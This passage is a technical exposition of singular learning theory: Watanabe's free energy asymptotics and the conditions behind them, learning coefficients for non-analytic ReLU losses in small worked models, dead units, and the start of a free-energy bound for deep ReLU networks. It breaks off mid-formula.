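# Singular learning theory beyond analytic models: ReLU networks, unrealizable truths and unbounded parameters

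## The free energy theorem and the assumptions behind it

Singular learning theory describes how Bayesian learning behaves when many different parameter settings of a model make the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it from 1999 onward with tools from algebraic geometry. The classical large-sample formulas apply to regular models, in which each parameter setting gives a different distribution and the fit worsens quadratically in every direction away from the best one. Neural networks are not regular, because if the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the output. The best parameters can therefore form curves and surfaces, which may cross one another. Watanabe calls such models singular, and *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) lists normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks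 among them.

The central result of the theory is a formula for how well a model and its prior predict a large sample. It replaces half the number of parameters, which appears in the classical formula, with a number called the learning coefficient. Watanabe's proof requires a log likelihood that is real analytic (equal to its own convergent Taylor series near every point), a bounded parameter set, and a true distribution that the model either contains or misses only in a harmless way. The ReLU activation function, max(0, t), has a kink at t = 0, so it is not analytic there. The weights of ReLU networks also have no natural bound, and nobody expects these networks to contain the true distribution of real data. Researchers still measure learning coefficients on them, so it matters which part of the theorem depends on which assumption.

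### Model, truth, prior and free energy

A model is a family of probability densities p(x|w), where the parameter w ranges over a set W in d-dimensional space. For a network that predicts y from x, a common choice is a normal distribution for y centred on the network's output, which makes the negative log likelihood a squared error plus a constant. The data X_1, ..., X_n are independent samples from an unknown density q(x), the truth. The prior phi(w) is a probability density on W that the statistician fixes before seeing data.

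Write L(w) for the average log loss, the expectation of -log p(X|w) under the truth, and L_n(w) for the same average over the n data points. Let w0 be any parameter that minimises L. Two objects then carry most of the theory:

K(w) = L(w) - L(w0), and the optimal set W0, where K(w) = 0.

The truth is realizable if some parameter reproduces q exactly. K(w) is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree. If the truth is unrealizable, K(w) is how much the loss at w exceeds the lowest loss the model can reach. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) instead uses K for the full divergence and subtracts its minimum separately.

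A Bayesian learner weights every parameter w by the posterior density, which is proportional to the prior phi(w) times the product of the p(X_i|w), and predicts with the weighted average of the densities p(x|w). The posterior's normalising constant is the marginal likelihood Z_n, the integral of that product against the prior. Z_n is the probability density of the whole sample under the model and prior. The free energy is F_n = -log Z_n, so a small free energy means that the model and prior together predicted the data well.

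The generalization error G_n is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the averaged prediction. It has a simple link to the free energy, which Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, derives in two lines. The predictive density at a new point X_(n+1) is exactly Z_(n+1)/Z_n. Taking minus logarithms and expectations gives

E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] - E[F_n] - S,

where S is the entropy of the truth. The expected generalization error is therefore the growth of the average free energy per data point, less an amount that no model can avoid.

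### What the theorem states

Under the conditions listed further on, Watanabe proved that as n grows

F_n = n L_n(w0) + lambda log n - (m-1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here lambda, the learning coefficient, is a positive rational number, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and d. O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability and, in this theorem, also converges in distribution. The leading term is the loss of the best parameter on the sample. The term lambda log n is the free energy added by not knowing where that parameter is.

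For a regular model, lambda = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the one behind the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in which each parameter adds a penalty of half a log n. The penalty is usually smaller for singular models. With a million data points, log n is about 13.8, so the penalty is about 691 for a regular model with 100 parameters and about 276 for a singular model of the same size with lambda = 20. The multiplicity matters much less, because log log n is only about 2.6 at the same n, which would be hard to tell apart from the random remainder.

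In the realizable case, the expected generalization error is lambda/n, up to terms smaller than 1/n. Subtracting successive free energies suggests this, because lambda log(n+1) - lambda log n is close to lambda/n and the linear terms cancel against S. It doesn't prove it, since a bounded remainder could still change by more than 1/n from one n to the next. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, derived the law by computing the expected losses directly. His calculation also covers unrealizable truths that satisfy the variance condition described below. The expected log loss is then L(w0) + lambda/n on new data and L(w0) + (lambda - 2 nu)/n on the training data. The constant nu, called the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log likelihood varies across the posterior.

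The theorem concerns the Bayesian posterior, and Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety* that it does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains real networks. The theorem is also purely asymptotic. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the O_p(1) term gives no explicit control at any finite n, so it develops a non-asymptotic version.

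### The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

Let V(e) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) below a small tolerance e. The learning coefficient and multiplicity are the numbers in the law

V(e) ~ c e^lambda (log 1/e)^(m-1) as e goes to 0,

with some constant c > 0. This definition makes sense whenever such a law holds, whether or not K is analytic. When K is real analytic, algebraic geometers know lambda under another name, the real log canonical threshold or RLCT. A small lambda means that near-optimal parameters are plentiful. Lau and colleagues put it in terms of information: when m = 1, the coefficient is the number of extra bits it takes to specify a near-optimal region after halving the tolerance.

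Take one parameter in [-1, 1] with a uniform prior and K = w^2. Then K is below e exactly when |w| is below e^(1/2), so V(e) = e^(1/2). The learning coefficient is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 1.

Now take two parameters, uniform on the square [-1, 1]^2, and K = w1^2 w2^2. Up to a factor 1/2, this K belongs to a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w1 w2 when the true mean is 0. The optimal set consists of both axes, which cross at the origin. Put s = e^(1/2), so that K is below e when |w1 w2| is below s. For a given w1, the values of w2 that qualify fill a fraction of their interval equal to s/|w1|, or all of it if |w1| is below s. Averaging over w1 gives s + s log(1/s), and therefore

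V(e) = e^(1/2) (1 + (1/2) log(1/e)).

So lambda is still 1/2, and m is 2. The extra parameter has added a logarithm and left the exponent alone.

In a regular model with d parameters, K is close to a positive definite quadratic form near its single minimum. The parameters with K below e fill an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to e^(1/2), so its volume is proportional to e^(d/2), which gives lambda = d/2 and m = 1. Singular models can have much larger volumes, even in two dimensions. With the same uniform prior and e = 0.0001, V(e) is about 0.00008 for the regular case K = w1^2 + w2^2 and about 0.056, or 700 times as large, for the singular case K = w1^2 w2^2.

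Lambda and m can also be computed from the zeta function, which is the integral of K(w)^z against the prior, as a function of a complex number z. For K = w^2 it equals 1/(2z+1), which has a pole at z = -1/2. For K = w1^2 w2^2 the integral is a product of two such factors, so the pole at -1/2 is double. In general the largest pole is at -lambda and has order m. *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) restates the known result that V(e) has a complete asymptotic expansion whose exponents come from the poles, with lambda as the leading exponent.

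Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, collect rules that make many cases routine. If K is a sum of two nonnegative functions of separate parameters, their learning coefficients add. If K is a product of such functions, its coefficient is the smaller of the two, and if the two are equal, their multiplicities add. For analytic K, they also give an upper bound on lambda of half the codimension of W0, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the set. Deep linear networks, which have no activation function, reach this bound exactly when the truth is a linear map that they can represent.

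Watanabe's review also gives the rule that if K1 is at most a constant times K2, under the same prior, then the coefficient of K1 is at most that of K2. The rule follows from comparing volumes and requires analyticity only as far as needed to establish that both coefficients exist. This makes it a natural tool for losses with kinks.

All of this has a local version. The local learning coefficient at a parameter w* that minimises the loss in its neighbourhood is the volume exponent for a small ball around w*. In the example K = w1^2 w2^2 it is 1/2 everywhere on the axes, with multiplicity 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere. Researchers estimate this local quantity on trained networks by sampling. Its role in Bayesian learning comes from a decomposition in the same review. Cut the prior into finitely many pieces, let piece k have lowest loss L(w_k) and coefficient lambda_k, and the free energy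 is, up to terms of order log log n, the minimum over k of

n L(w_k) + lambda_k log n.

If two regions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the smaller coefficient, by odds that grow as a power of n. If their losses differ, the region with lower loss eventually has most of the posterior, because the loss term in the free energy grows as n and the coefficient term only as log n. At moderate n, a region with slightly higher loss but a smaller coefficient can hold most of the posterior, then lose it rather abruptly as data accumulate. Watanabe calls this a phase transition.

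### The deterministic stage of the proof

The proof begins by factoring exp(-n L_n(w0)) out of the marginal likelihood, which leaves the integral of exp(-n K_n(w)) against the prior, where K_n(w) = L_n(w) - L_n(w0). This step is exact. K_n is random, with expectation K. It is easier to treat the integral with K in place of K_n first, and then account for the randomness of K_n. The two stages need different assumptions, and a model can violate those of one stage while satisfying those of the other.

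The factor exp(-nK) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and close to 0 where K is far above it, so the integral should be roughly V(1/n). The exact statement is that it equals the integral of exp(-s) V(s/n) over s from 0 to infinity. Inserting the volume law gives

c Gamma(lambda+1) n^(-lambda) (log n)^(m-1)

to leading order, where Gamma is the gamma function. Minus the logarithm of this is lambda log n - (m-1) log log n plus a constant, which is already the shape of the theorem. Nothing in the calculation uses analyticity. Watanabe needs analyticity one step earlier, to guarantee that V(e) obeys such a law at all.

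The guarantee comes from resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. For a nonnegative real analytic K on a compact set, there is a change of variables w = g(u), from a d-dimensional manifold covered by finitely many coordinate charts, such that in each chart

K(g(u)) = u1^(2k1) u2^(2k2) ... ud^(2kd),

while the prior times the Jacobian of g becomes |u1^h1 ... ud^hd| times a smooth positive function. The k's and h's are nonnegative whole numbers. However tangled W0 was, K is now a single monomial, written u^(2k) for short, and the zeta function can be integrated one coordinate at a time. Coordinate j contributes a pole at -(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). So lambda is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain it. This is also why lambda is rational.

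For a regular model, the change of variables is w1 = u1 and wj = u1 uj for the other coordinates. Then w1^2 + ... + wd^2 becomes u1^2 times the positive factor 1 + u2^2 + ... + ud^2, and the Jacobian is |u1|^(d-1). So 2k1 = 2 and h1 = d - 1, and the formula gives (h1 + 1)/(2k1) = d/2.

Watanabe's 2012 paper works out a less obvious case, a small neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)^2 + a^2 b^4. In one of the four charts, he sets a = a', b = b' and c = a'b'(b'c' - 1). Then ab + c = a'b'^2 c', so K = a'^2 b'^4 (c'^2 + 1), and the Jacobian is |a'b'^2|. The coordinate a' gives (1+1)/2 = 1 and b' gives (2+1)/4 = 3/4. No other chart gives a smaller value, so lambda = 3/4, half that of a regular model with three parameters. The sum and product rules give the same result. If ab + c replaces c as a variable, K is the square of that variable plus a^2 b^4, and these two terms contribute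 1/2 and 1/4, which add to 3/4.

### The random stage of the proof

To restore the randomness, define the log likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w0) - log p(x|w). Its expectation under the truth is K(w), and its average over the data is K_n(w). A model with one parameter shows what has to happen. Let p(x|w) be the normal density with mean w and variance 1, and let the true mean be 0. Then f(x, w) = w^2/2 - xw = w (w/2 - x), and

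n K_n(w) = n w^2/2 - n^(1/2) w xi_n,

where xi_n is the sum of the data divided by n^(1/2), a standard normal variable. In the region that dominates the integral, w is of order n^(-1/2), so signal and noise are both of order 1. Carrying out the Gaussian integral gives (1/2) log n minus xi_n^2/2 plus a constant. The noise has moved the free energy by a bounded random amount and has not touched the coefficient of log n.

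The calculation worked because f contains the factor w, which is the square root of K up to a constant. In the general proof the change of variables from the deterministic stage must do the same for f, that is, it must bring it to the form

f(x, g(u)) = u^k a(x, u),

where u^k is the product of the uj^kj, so that its square is K, and a(x, u) is analytic in u. Relatively finite variance, the condition that the mean of f is at least a constant times its mean square, is what secures this factorization. One can then write

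n K_n(g(u)) = n u^(2k) - n^(1/2) u^k xi_n(u),

where xi_n(u) is n^(-1/2) times the sum of u^k - a(X_i, u) over the data. This is an empirical process, a random function on the manifold with expectation zero at every point. As n grows it converges in distribution to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

Substituting t = n u^(2k) turns the exponent in the integral into -t plus or minus t^(1/2) xi_n(u), which depends on n only through xi_n, and xi_n converges. The integral therefore has the same powers of n and log n as in the deterministic stage, multiplied by a random quantity that converges in distribution. Minus the logarithm of that quantity is the O_p(1) remainder. For a regular model whose truth is realizable, the remainder's limit is a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, as Levine notes. For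 a singular model, the limit is generally a more complicated functional of the Gaussian process.

Parameters far from W0 need a separate argument, because noise could make them appear to fit well. Where K is at least some fixed tolerance e, the signal nK is at least ne, while the noise is at most n^(1/2) times the supremum over W of another empirical process. Watanabe shows that this supremum converges in distribution, so it stays bounded in probability and the contribution of these parameters is exponentially small.

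### Which condition serves which stage

Watanabe's 2012 paper states four fundamental conditions, on top of a standing assumption that some minimiser w0 lies in the interior of W.

1. The set W is compact and has an interior, and finitely many analytic inequalities cut out its boundary. Compactness serves both stages. It keeps the number of charts finite in the deterministic stage, and in the random stage it helps to bound the noise over all of W at once. The analytic boundary belongs to the deterministic stage, where one resolution can simplify the boundary functions together with K.

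2. The prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a positive smooth one. This belongs to the deterministic stage, since the prior contributes to the exponents h_j. The condition lets the prior vanish on part of W0, but at a cost: Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is zero at singularities and pushes lambda up to d/2 or more. Most authors therefore assume, as Lau and colleagues do, that the prior is positive on W0, in which case lambda depends on K alone. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, require both factors of the prior to be positive. They assume in addition that, for every e > 0, the parameters with K above 0 and at most e have positive prior probability, so that the pole that defines lambda exists.

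3. The map from w to the function f(·, w) is analytic as a function-valued map, on an open set that contains W. In other words, f has a convergent power series in w whose coefficients are functions of x with finite s-th moments. Watanabe takes s of at least 6; Troiani and Murfet take s of at least 2 and add integrability bounds. Both stages rely on this condition. Averaging over x makes K analytic, which the deterministic stage needs, while the random stage needs the analytic factor a(x, u) and the convergence of the empirical process. It is a stronger demand than analyticity of K, because averaging over x can smooth out a kink that f has at each single x.

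4. Relatively finite variance holds near W0: there is a constant c > 0 such that E[f] is at least c E[f^2]. Only the random stage uses it. It holds automatically if the truth is realizable, or if the model is regular for it. At an optimal parameter E[f] is zero, so the condition forces f to be zero as well, and all optimal parameters must give the same distribution. If the truth is unrealizable and the model singular, the condition can fail. For networks trained on real data, Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is.

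These conditions are sufficient, but Lau and colleagues do not claim that they are necessary, and say that most can be relaxed case by case. One example for the deterministic stage is K = |w| with a uniform prior on [-1, 1]. K has a kink at its minimum, so it is not analytic there, but V(e) = e and the volume law still holds with lambda = 1 and m = 1. The integral of exp(-nK) therefore behaves as it does for an analytic K. However, lambda exceeds 1/2, which is its upper bound for an analytic K with a single minimum in one dimension.

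The function K = exp(-1/w^2), with K(0) = 0, has derivatives of every order, unlike |w|, but it is not analytic either, because its Taylor series at 0 is identically zero. Here V(e) = (log 1/e)^(-1/2) for small e, which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of e. There is therefore no positive learning coefficient, and minus the logarithm of the integral grows only like (1/2) log log n. So the volume law can hold for a function with a kink and fail for an infinitely differentiable one. For a model outside Watanabe's conditions, the volume law and the control of the noise each need a separate argument.

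## One ReLU unit: where the loss stops being analytic

A network with a single ReLU unit is small enough that K can be computed exactly, and it violates Watanabe's conditions in several ways. In the models below, the data are pairs (x, y), and y given x is normal with variance 1 and mean equal to the network's output. The true distribution has the same form, with some true function as the mean. K is then half the squared difference between the two functions, averaged over the inputs x.

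### A unit with a free slope

Let the output be max(0, wx), with a uniform prior for w on [-1, 1], and let the true function be zero. Suppose first that x is uniform on [0, 1]. For positive w the unit outputs wx, so K = (w^2/2) E[x^2] = w^2/6. For negative w it outputs zero on every input, which is exactly right, so K = 0. The optimal set W0 is the interval [-1, 0], half of the parameter set, and

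V(e) = 1/2 + (1/2)(6e)^(1/2),

which tends to 1/2. The volume law holds with lambda = 0 and m = 1.

A free energy calculation gives the same result. For w at or below 0, the log likelihood ratio is zero for any data, so this half of the prior contributes exactly 1/2 to the integral of exp(-n K_n). The other half contributes an amount of order n^(-1/2). The free energy therefore exceeds n L_n(w0) by log 2, about 0.69, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. For a regular model with one parameter, the leading term of the excess is (1/2) log n, or about 6.9 at a million data points.

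This K is not analytic, because an analytic function that vanishes on a subinterval vanishes on the whole interval. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) accordingly takes the RLCT lambda to be greater than 0 and at most d/2. That range excludes 0, but the free energy formula is still correct with lambda = 0.

Now let x be uniform on [-1, 1]. A positive w makes the unit active on the positive inputs and a negative w on the negative ones, so K = w^2/12 on both sides. This K is analytic, with lambda = 1/2, and the deterministic stage of Watanabe's proof goes through without change. The random stage doesn't. The log likelihood ratio is

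f(x, y, w) = max(0, wx)^2/2 - y max(0, wx),

and the proof needs it to be w times a function that is analytic in w. Divide f by w and let w go to 0. From the right the limit is -y max(0, x), and from the left it is -y min(0, x). For a positive input the left-hand limit is zero and the right-hand one is not. For a negative input it is the other way round. The quotient is not even continuous at w = 0, let alone analytic. Relatively finite variance does hold here, since E[f] is at least (2/5) E[f^2], but that condition delivers the factorization only when f is analytic to begin with.

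The conclusion can be rescued by hand. Let xi_R be n^(-1/2) times the sum of x_i y_i over the positive inputs, and xi_L the same sum over the negative inputs. To leading order,

n K_n(w) = n w^2/12 - n^(1/2) w xi_R for w > 0,

and the same formula with xi_L holds for w < 0. Each half-line contributes n^(-1/2) times a positive random number, so the penalty is still (1/2) log n. Only the bounded remainder changes, because it now depends on two independent normal variables where a regular model has one.

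### A unit with a movable hinge

Next fix the slope at 1 and let the hinge move. The output is max(0, x-b), x is uniform on [0, 1], and the true function has its hinge at b0, strictly between 0 and 1. Write s = b - b0. If s is positive, the two functions differ by x - b0 for inputs between b0 and b, and by s for inputs above b. Integrating the squares gives s^3/3 + s^2 (1-b0-s). If s is negative, the same calculation gives |s|^3/3 + s^2 (1-b0). Halving both,

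K = (1-b0) s^2/2 - s^3/3 for s > 0,

K = (1-b0) s^2/2 - s^3/6 for s < 0.

The two formulas have the same value, slope and second derivative at s = 0. The third derivative is -2 on the right and -1 on the left, so K is twice but not three times differentiable at the truth. An analytic function has derivatives of every order, so K is not analytic there. This does not affect the learning coefficient, because the quadratic term dominates both formulas close to the truth. V(e) is therefore proportional to e^(1/2) to leading order, which gives lambda = 1/2 and m = 1.

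This is essentially Example 4 in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020). They put the true hinge at 0 and take x uniform on [-N, N]. Up to a constant factor, this gives K = N b^2 - 2b^3/3 for b between 0 and N, and K = N b^2 - b^3/3 for b between -N and 0. They call this the minimal counterexample to the analyticity of K, and infer that it is strictly speaking incorrect to talk of the RLCT of a ReLU network. Their numerical estimates for small ReLU networks are nevertheless close to those for an analytic substitute.

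The terminological point is right, since the RLCT is defined for analytic functions. But both formulas lie between N b^2/3 and 4N b^2/3, so V(e) lies between two constant multiples of e^(1/2). The example shows that resolution of singularities does not apply directly to K, but it gives no reason to doubt that the volume exponent exists.

In the random stage, too, the noise has the same limit as in a regular model. Let s = h/n^(1/2), the scale that dominates the integral. The noise in n K_n is a sum of terms e_i r_i, where e_i is the normal error in y_i and r_i is the difference between the two outputs at x_i. If r_i were -s for every input above b0 and 0 for every input below, the noise would be linear in s, as in a regular model. Only the inputs between b0 and b differ from this, each by at most |s|. Their total contribution to the difference has variance n|s|^3/3 = |h|^3/(3 n^(1/2)), which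 goes to zero. Since moving the hinge from b to b' changes the output by at most |b-b'|, the approximation is also uniform over bounded ranges of h. The penalty is therefore (1/2) log n.

So the model with the analytic K, the one with a free slope, has the rougher noise, because every input switches the unit at the true parameter, w = 0. In the model with a movable hinge, each input switches the unit at its own value of b, and few of these values are close enough to b0 to matter.

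### How averaging over inputs smooths the loss

In larger networks the same thing happens in more dimensions. A first-layer unit max(0, w·x + b) switches on or off at a data point x_i when (w, b) crosses the hyperplane w·x_i + b = 0. For units in deeper layers, the switching surfaces are curved. These surfaces divide parameter space into cells. Inside a cell, no unit switches at any data point, so the network's outputs on the data and the empirical squared loss are polynomials in the parameters. The loss can have kinks at the walls between cells.

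The walls between cells are thin, but they matter because the minima of some losses lie on them. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) studies the hinge loss, a piecewise linear classification loss. Inside each cell, this loss is a multilinear function of the parameters, so it has no minimum in the cell's interior unless it is constant there. The paper concludes that, for many fully connected networks, every minimum with nonzero loss is a point where the loss is not differentiable.

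K is an average over the whole input distribution, so each single input, with its own wall, has weight zero if the inputs have a density. This makes K smoother than the empirical loss. The movable hinge shows by how much. For a fixed input x, the loss (1/2)(max(0, x-b) - max(0, x-b0))^2 has second derivative 1 in b when b is below x, and 0 when b is above x. The average of this over x is 1 - b, which is perfectly analytic. But the second derivative of K, from the formulas above, is

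1 - b - max(0, s).

The missing term comes from the walls, where b equals an input x. As b passes x, the slope in b of the loss on that input drops from max(0, x-b0) to zero. Averaging these drops over the inputs gives -max(0, s), so the ReLU kink moves into the second derivative of the averaged loss.

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, treats the general case by taking derivatives as generalized functions, so that a jump in slope contributes a concentrated mass to the second derivative. For ReLU networks with squared or cross-entropy loss, the second derivative of the loss at a single data point has a regular part and a singular part, which is concentrated on the interfaces between activation regions. Expectation and differentiation can be swapped only if the singular part is kept. In the hinge model, all of the non-analyticity comes from this singular part.

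How smooth K is therefore depends on the inputs near the hinge. If they have a continuous density, the third derivative of K jumps at the truth by the density at b0. If there are no inputs in some interval around b0, K is exactly quadratic near the truth. If a positive fraction p of the inputs equals b0, the second derivative already jumps, by p. The same architecture can thus have an analytic K for one input distribution and a non-analytic K for another.

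The smoothing also depends on which parameters vary. For networks with one hidden layer and inputs on [0, 1], *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2021) proves that the population loss is analytic in the output weights and output bias everywhere. The loss is not differentiable in the hidden weights and biases at some parameter values, but if the true function is affine, it is differentiable at every global minimum.

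### A student unit and a teacher unit

With several inputs a weight vector can turn as well as stretch, and the kink takes another form. Let x be a standard Gaussian vector in dimension d, at least 2. The student outputs max(0, w·x) and the true function, the teacher, is max(0, v·x) for a fixed nonzero v. Since a unit is active on half the inputs, the mean of max(0, w·x)^2 is |w|^2/2. Expanding the square,

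K = |w|^2/4 + |v|^2/4 - E[max(0, w·x) max(0, v·x)].

The last expectation has a closed form. It is half of what Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, call the arc-cosine kernel of degree 1. They arrive at it by averaging over random weights with two inputs fixed, which is the same integral with the roles exchanged. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, give a short derivation. Only the components of x in the plane of w and v matter. In polar coordinates, both units are active on a wedge of angle pi - theta, where theta is the angle between w and v, taken between 0 and pi. Integrating over the radius and then over the wedge gives

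(|w||v|/(2 pi)) (sin theta + (pi - theta) cos theta).

The part with pi cos theta is w·v/2, which combines with the squared lengths to complete a square:

K = |w-v|^2/4 - (|w||v|/(2 pi)) (sin theta - theta cos theta).

For small angles sin theta - theta cos theta is close to theta^3/3, so the correction is close to |w||v| theta^3/(6 pi).

The angle theta has no sign. Let v have length 1, and move w away from v at right angles by a distance t, to either side. The formula becomes exactly

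K = t^2/4 - (|t| - arctan|t|)/(2 pi),

which is t^2/4 - |t|^3/(6 pi) up to higher-order terms. The third derivative of |t|^3 jumps from -6 to 6 at t = 0, so K is again twice but not three times differentiable at the truth. The failure is confined to weights parallel to v. It occurs all along the line through 0 and v, and the truth always lies on that line. In dimension 1 there is no room to turn, and K is analytic near v.

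The loss looks less smooth as a function of u, the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (2023) gives the second derivative in u of the interaction between two units of length 1 as 1/(2 pi (1-u^2)^(1/2)), which becomes infinite as the weights align. The singularity is milder in terms of w because 1 - u is quadratic in the displacement of w, so a term of order (1-u)^(3/2) is cubic in that displacement.

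The quadratic term |w-v|^2/4 determines the learning coefficient. At t = 0.1 the cubic correction is about 2 percent of this term, and the percentage shrinks in proportion to t. The parameters with K below e fill approximately a ball of radius 2 e^(1/2), so lambda = d/2 and m = 1, as in a regular model. The noise also behaves as it did for the hinge. Exactly one of the student and teacher is active on only a fraction theta/pi of the inputs, and their outputs differ little there.

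The argument requires K to be twice continuously differentiable near the truth, with a positive definite Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) there. A kink that first appears in the third derivative then does not affect lambda. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) show that both conditions hold for a sum of k student units and a teacher with k orthogonal units of length 1, in input dimension d ≥ k. The mean squared error is twice continuously differentiable wherever no student weight vector is zero, and at each global minimum the Hessian's eigenvalues are at least 1/4 - 1/(2 pi), about 0.09. There are kd parameters, so lambda = kd/2. Arjevani and Field add that such losses are typically not three times differentiable where weight vectors are parallel, which includes the global minima.

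All of these models fix the outgoing weight of each unit at 1. Murfet and colleagues show that if this weight is free, the Hessian of K is degenerate at every true parameter with a nonzero hidden weight or bias. The degeneracy comes from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, which *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) describes for general architectures. The criterion above is then inconclusive, and one has to examine the directions in the Hessian's null space.

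### A kink that changes the exponent

Degenerate directions also appear with outgoing weights fixed when the student has more units than the teacher. Safran and colleagues show that when two student units learn one teacher unit v of length 1, the global minima are the pairs w1 = alpha v, w2 = (1-alpha) v with alpha between 0 and 1, which form a line segment. They also prove that every neighbourhood of a minimum with both weights nonzero contains a point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss is not locally convex there.

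The learning coefficient there can be found directly. Starting from a minimum with alpha strictly between 0 and 1, tilt the two units in opposite directions by a vector q perpendicular to v, so that w1 = alpha v + q and w2 = (1-alpha) v - q. The weights still add up to v. On inputs where w1·x and w2·x have the same sign, the student's output is exactly right. Where the signs differ, the error is the smaller of |w1·x| and |w2·x|, which is at most |q·x|. The signs differ on a fraction of the inputs proportional to |q|, so the mean squared error is of order |q| times |q|^2. Doing the integral gives, to leading order,

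K = |q|^3 / (3 pi alpha (1-alpha)).

If the weights add up to v + u instead, K gains a term |u|^2/4. The cross term is at most of order |u||q|^2, because the error due to q is confined to a thin wedge of inputs, and this is too small to matter. Near the minimum, then, K lies between constant multiples of |u|^2 + |q|^3. The vector u has d components, which contribute 1/2 each to the exponent. The vector q has d-1 components, which contribute 1/3 each, and moving along the segment contributes nothing. The local learning coefficient is

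lambda = d/2 + (d-1)/3.

In dimension 2 this is 4/3, compared with 2 for a regular model with the same four parameters. A nonnegative analytic function of one variable starts with an even power at its minimum, so a single direction can contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, but never 1/3. Here the kink is the leading term in its directions and determines the exponent, so an analytic calculation that ignored it would get lambda wrong. The volume law still holds because global subanalyticity can replace analyticity in the deterministic stage, and Arjevani (2023) observes in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that the Gaussian student-teacher loss has this property.

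### Dead units

The unit with a free slope and inputs on [0, 1] failed in another way. Its lambda was 0 because the unit never switched on over a whole interval of parameters, not because of a kink at a single point. A unit that outputs zero on every input the data can contain is called dead. Arjevani and Field mention "neuron death" as a drawback of ReLU in training, since the gradient for a dead unit's incoming weights is zero and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. For the Bayesian posterior, which doesn't have to move through parameter space, dead units contribute volume.

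A dead unit lowers the learning coefficient only if the model can fit the truth equally well without it. In the hinge model, the unit is dead on [0, 1] for every b above 1, and K has the constant value (1-b0)^3/6 there. This value is positive, so the plateau does not affect the volume law. If the true function were zero on [0, 1], the plateau would be optimal and lambda would be 0.

In a larger network, surplus units can die while the others fit the truth. Suppose that all inputs have length at most R. A first-layer unit max(0, w·x + b) is then dead whenever b is below -R|w|, which is a solid cone in the space of (w, b). With one input, R = 1 and independent standard normal priors, a quarter of the prior lies in this cone. Take a network with one hidden layer whose prior treats the units independently, and add j surplus units, each with prior probability p of being dead. When they are all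 dead, the network computes exactly what the smaller network computes, on every data point. The marginal likelihood of the large network is therefore at least p^j times that of the small one, and

F_n (large) is at most F_n (small) + j log(1/p).

This holds for every data set and every n, without assuming analyticity or realizability. With p = 1/4, the penalty for a surplus unit is at most 1.39. Because this bound doesn't grow with n, extra units never raise the learning coefficient in this setting.

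This does not happen in networks with an analytic activation such as tanh, where a surplus unit contributes nothing to the output only if some weights satisfy an equation, for instance if its outgoing weight is zero. To keep K below e, the outgoing weight has to be within about e^(1/2) of zero, which has prior probability of order e^(1/2). The same comparison therefore no longer rules out an increase in lambda, but limits it to at most 1/2 per surplus unit. The true increase may be smaller.

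Exactly dead units depend on bounded inputs. Take the output max(0, wx - 1) with a standard Gaussian input and a true function of zero. For small w the unit is active only when |x| exceeds 1/|w|, which is rare but not impossible, and K is close to

|w|^5 exp(-1/(2w^2)) / (2 pi)^(1/2).

Apart from constants and the power of w in front, this is the function exp(-1/w^2) from the previous section, so again there is no positive learning coefficient. Gaussian inputs smooth the kink away completely, and the volume law with its whole-number multiplicity no longer holds.

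Leaky ReLU, which Arjevani and Field describe as one remedy for neuron death, gives the unit a small slope, such as 0.01, where ReLU outputs zero. With a slope of 0.01, in the model with a free slope w and inputs on [0, 1], K is w^2/60000 for negative w instead of zero. The optimal set shrinks to the point w = 0, and lambda rises from 0 to 1/2. But until n is well above 60,000, exp(-nK) stays close to 1 over most of the negative half of the parameter range, and the free energy is nearly that of a dead unit.

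## Deep ReLU networks with more layers than the truth needs: an upper bound

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the surplus units can all die, which adds an amount to the free energy that does not grow with n. A whole surplus layer can't die, because then no signal would get past it, but it can pass its input on without distortion. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, use these two facts to derive an upper bound on the mean free energy of deep ReLU networks. The coefficient of log n in their bound does not depend on the number of surplus layers.

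### The theorem

Number the layers from 1, the input, to N, the output, and let H_k be the width of layer k. Hidden units are ReLU units with biases, and the output has normal noise of variance 1. The data come from a smaller network of the same kind, with N* layers of widths H*_k and d* weights and biases in total. The model must be large enough to contain this network. It has the same inputs and outputs, its hidden layers are at least as wide as the corresponding true ones, and each surplus layer is at least as wide as the last true hidden layer. Then

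E[F_n] ≤ nS + lambda_ReLU log n + C,

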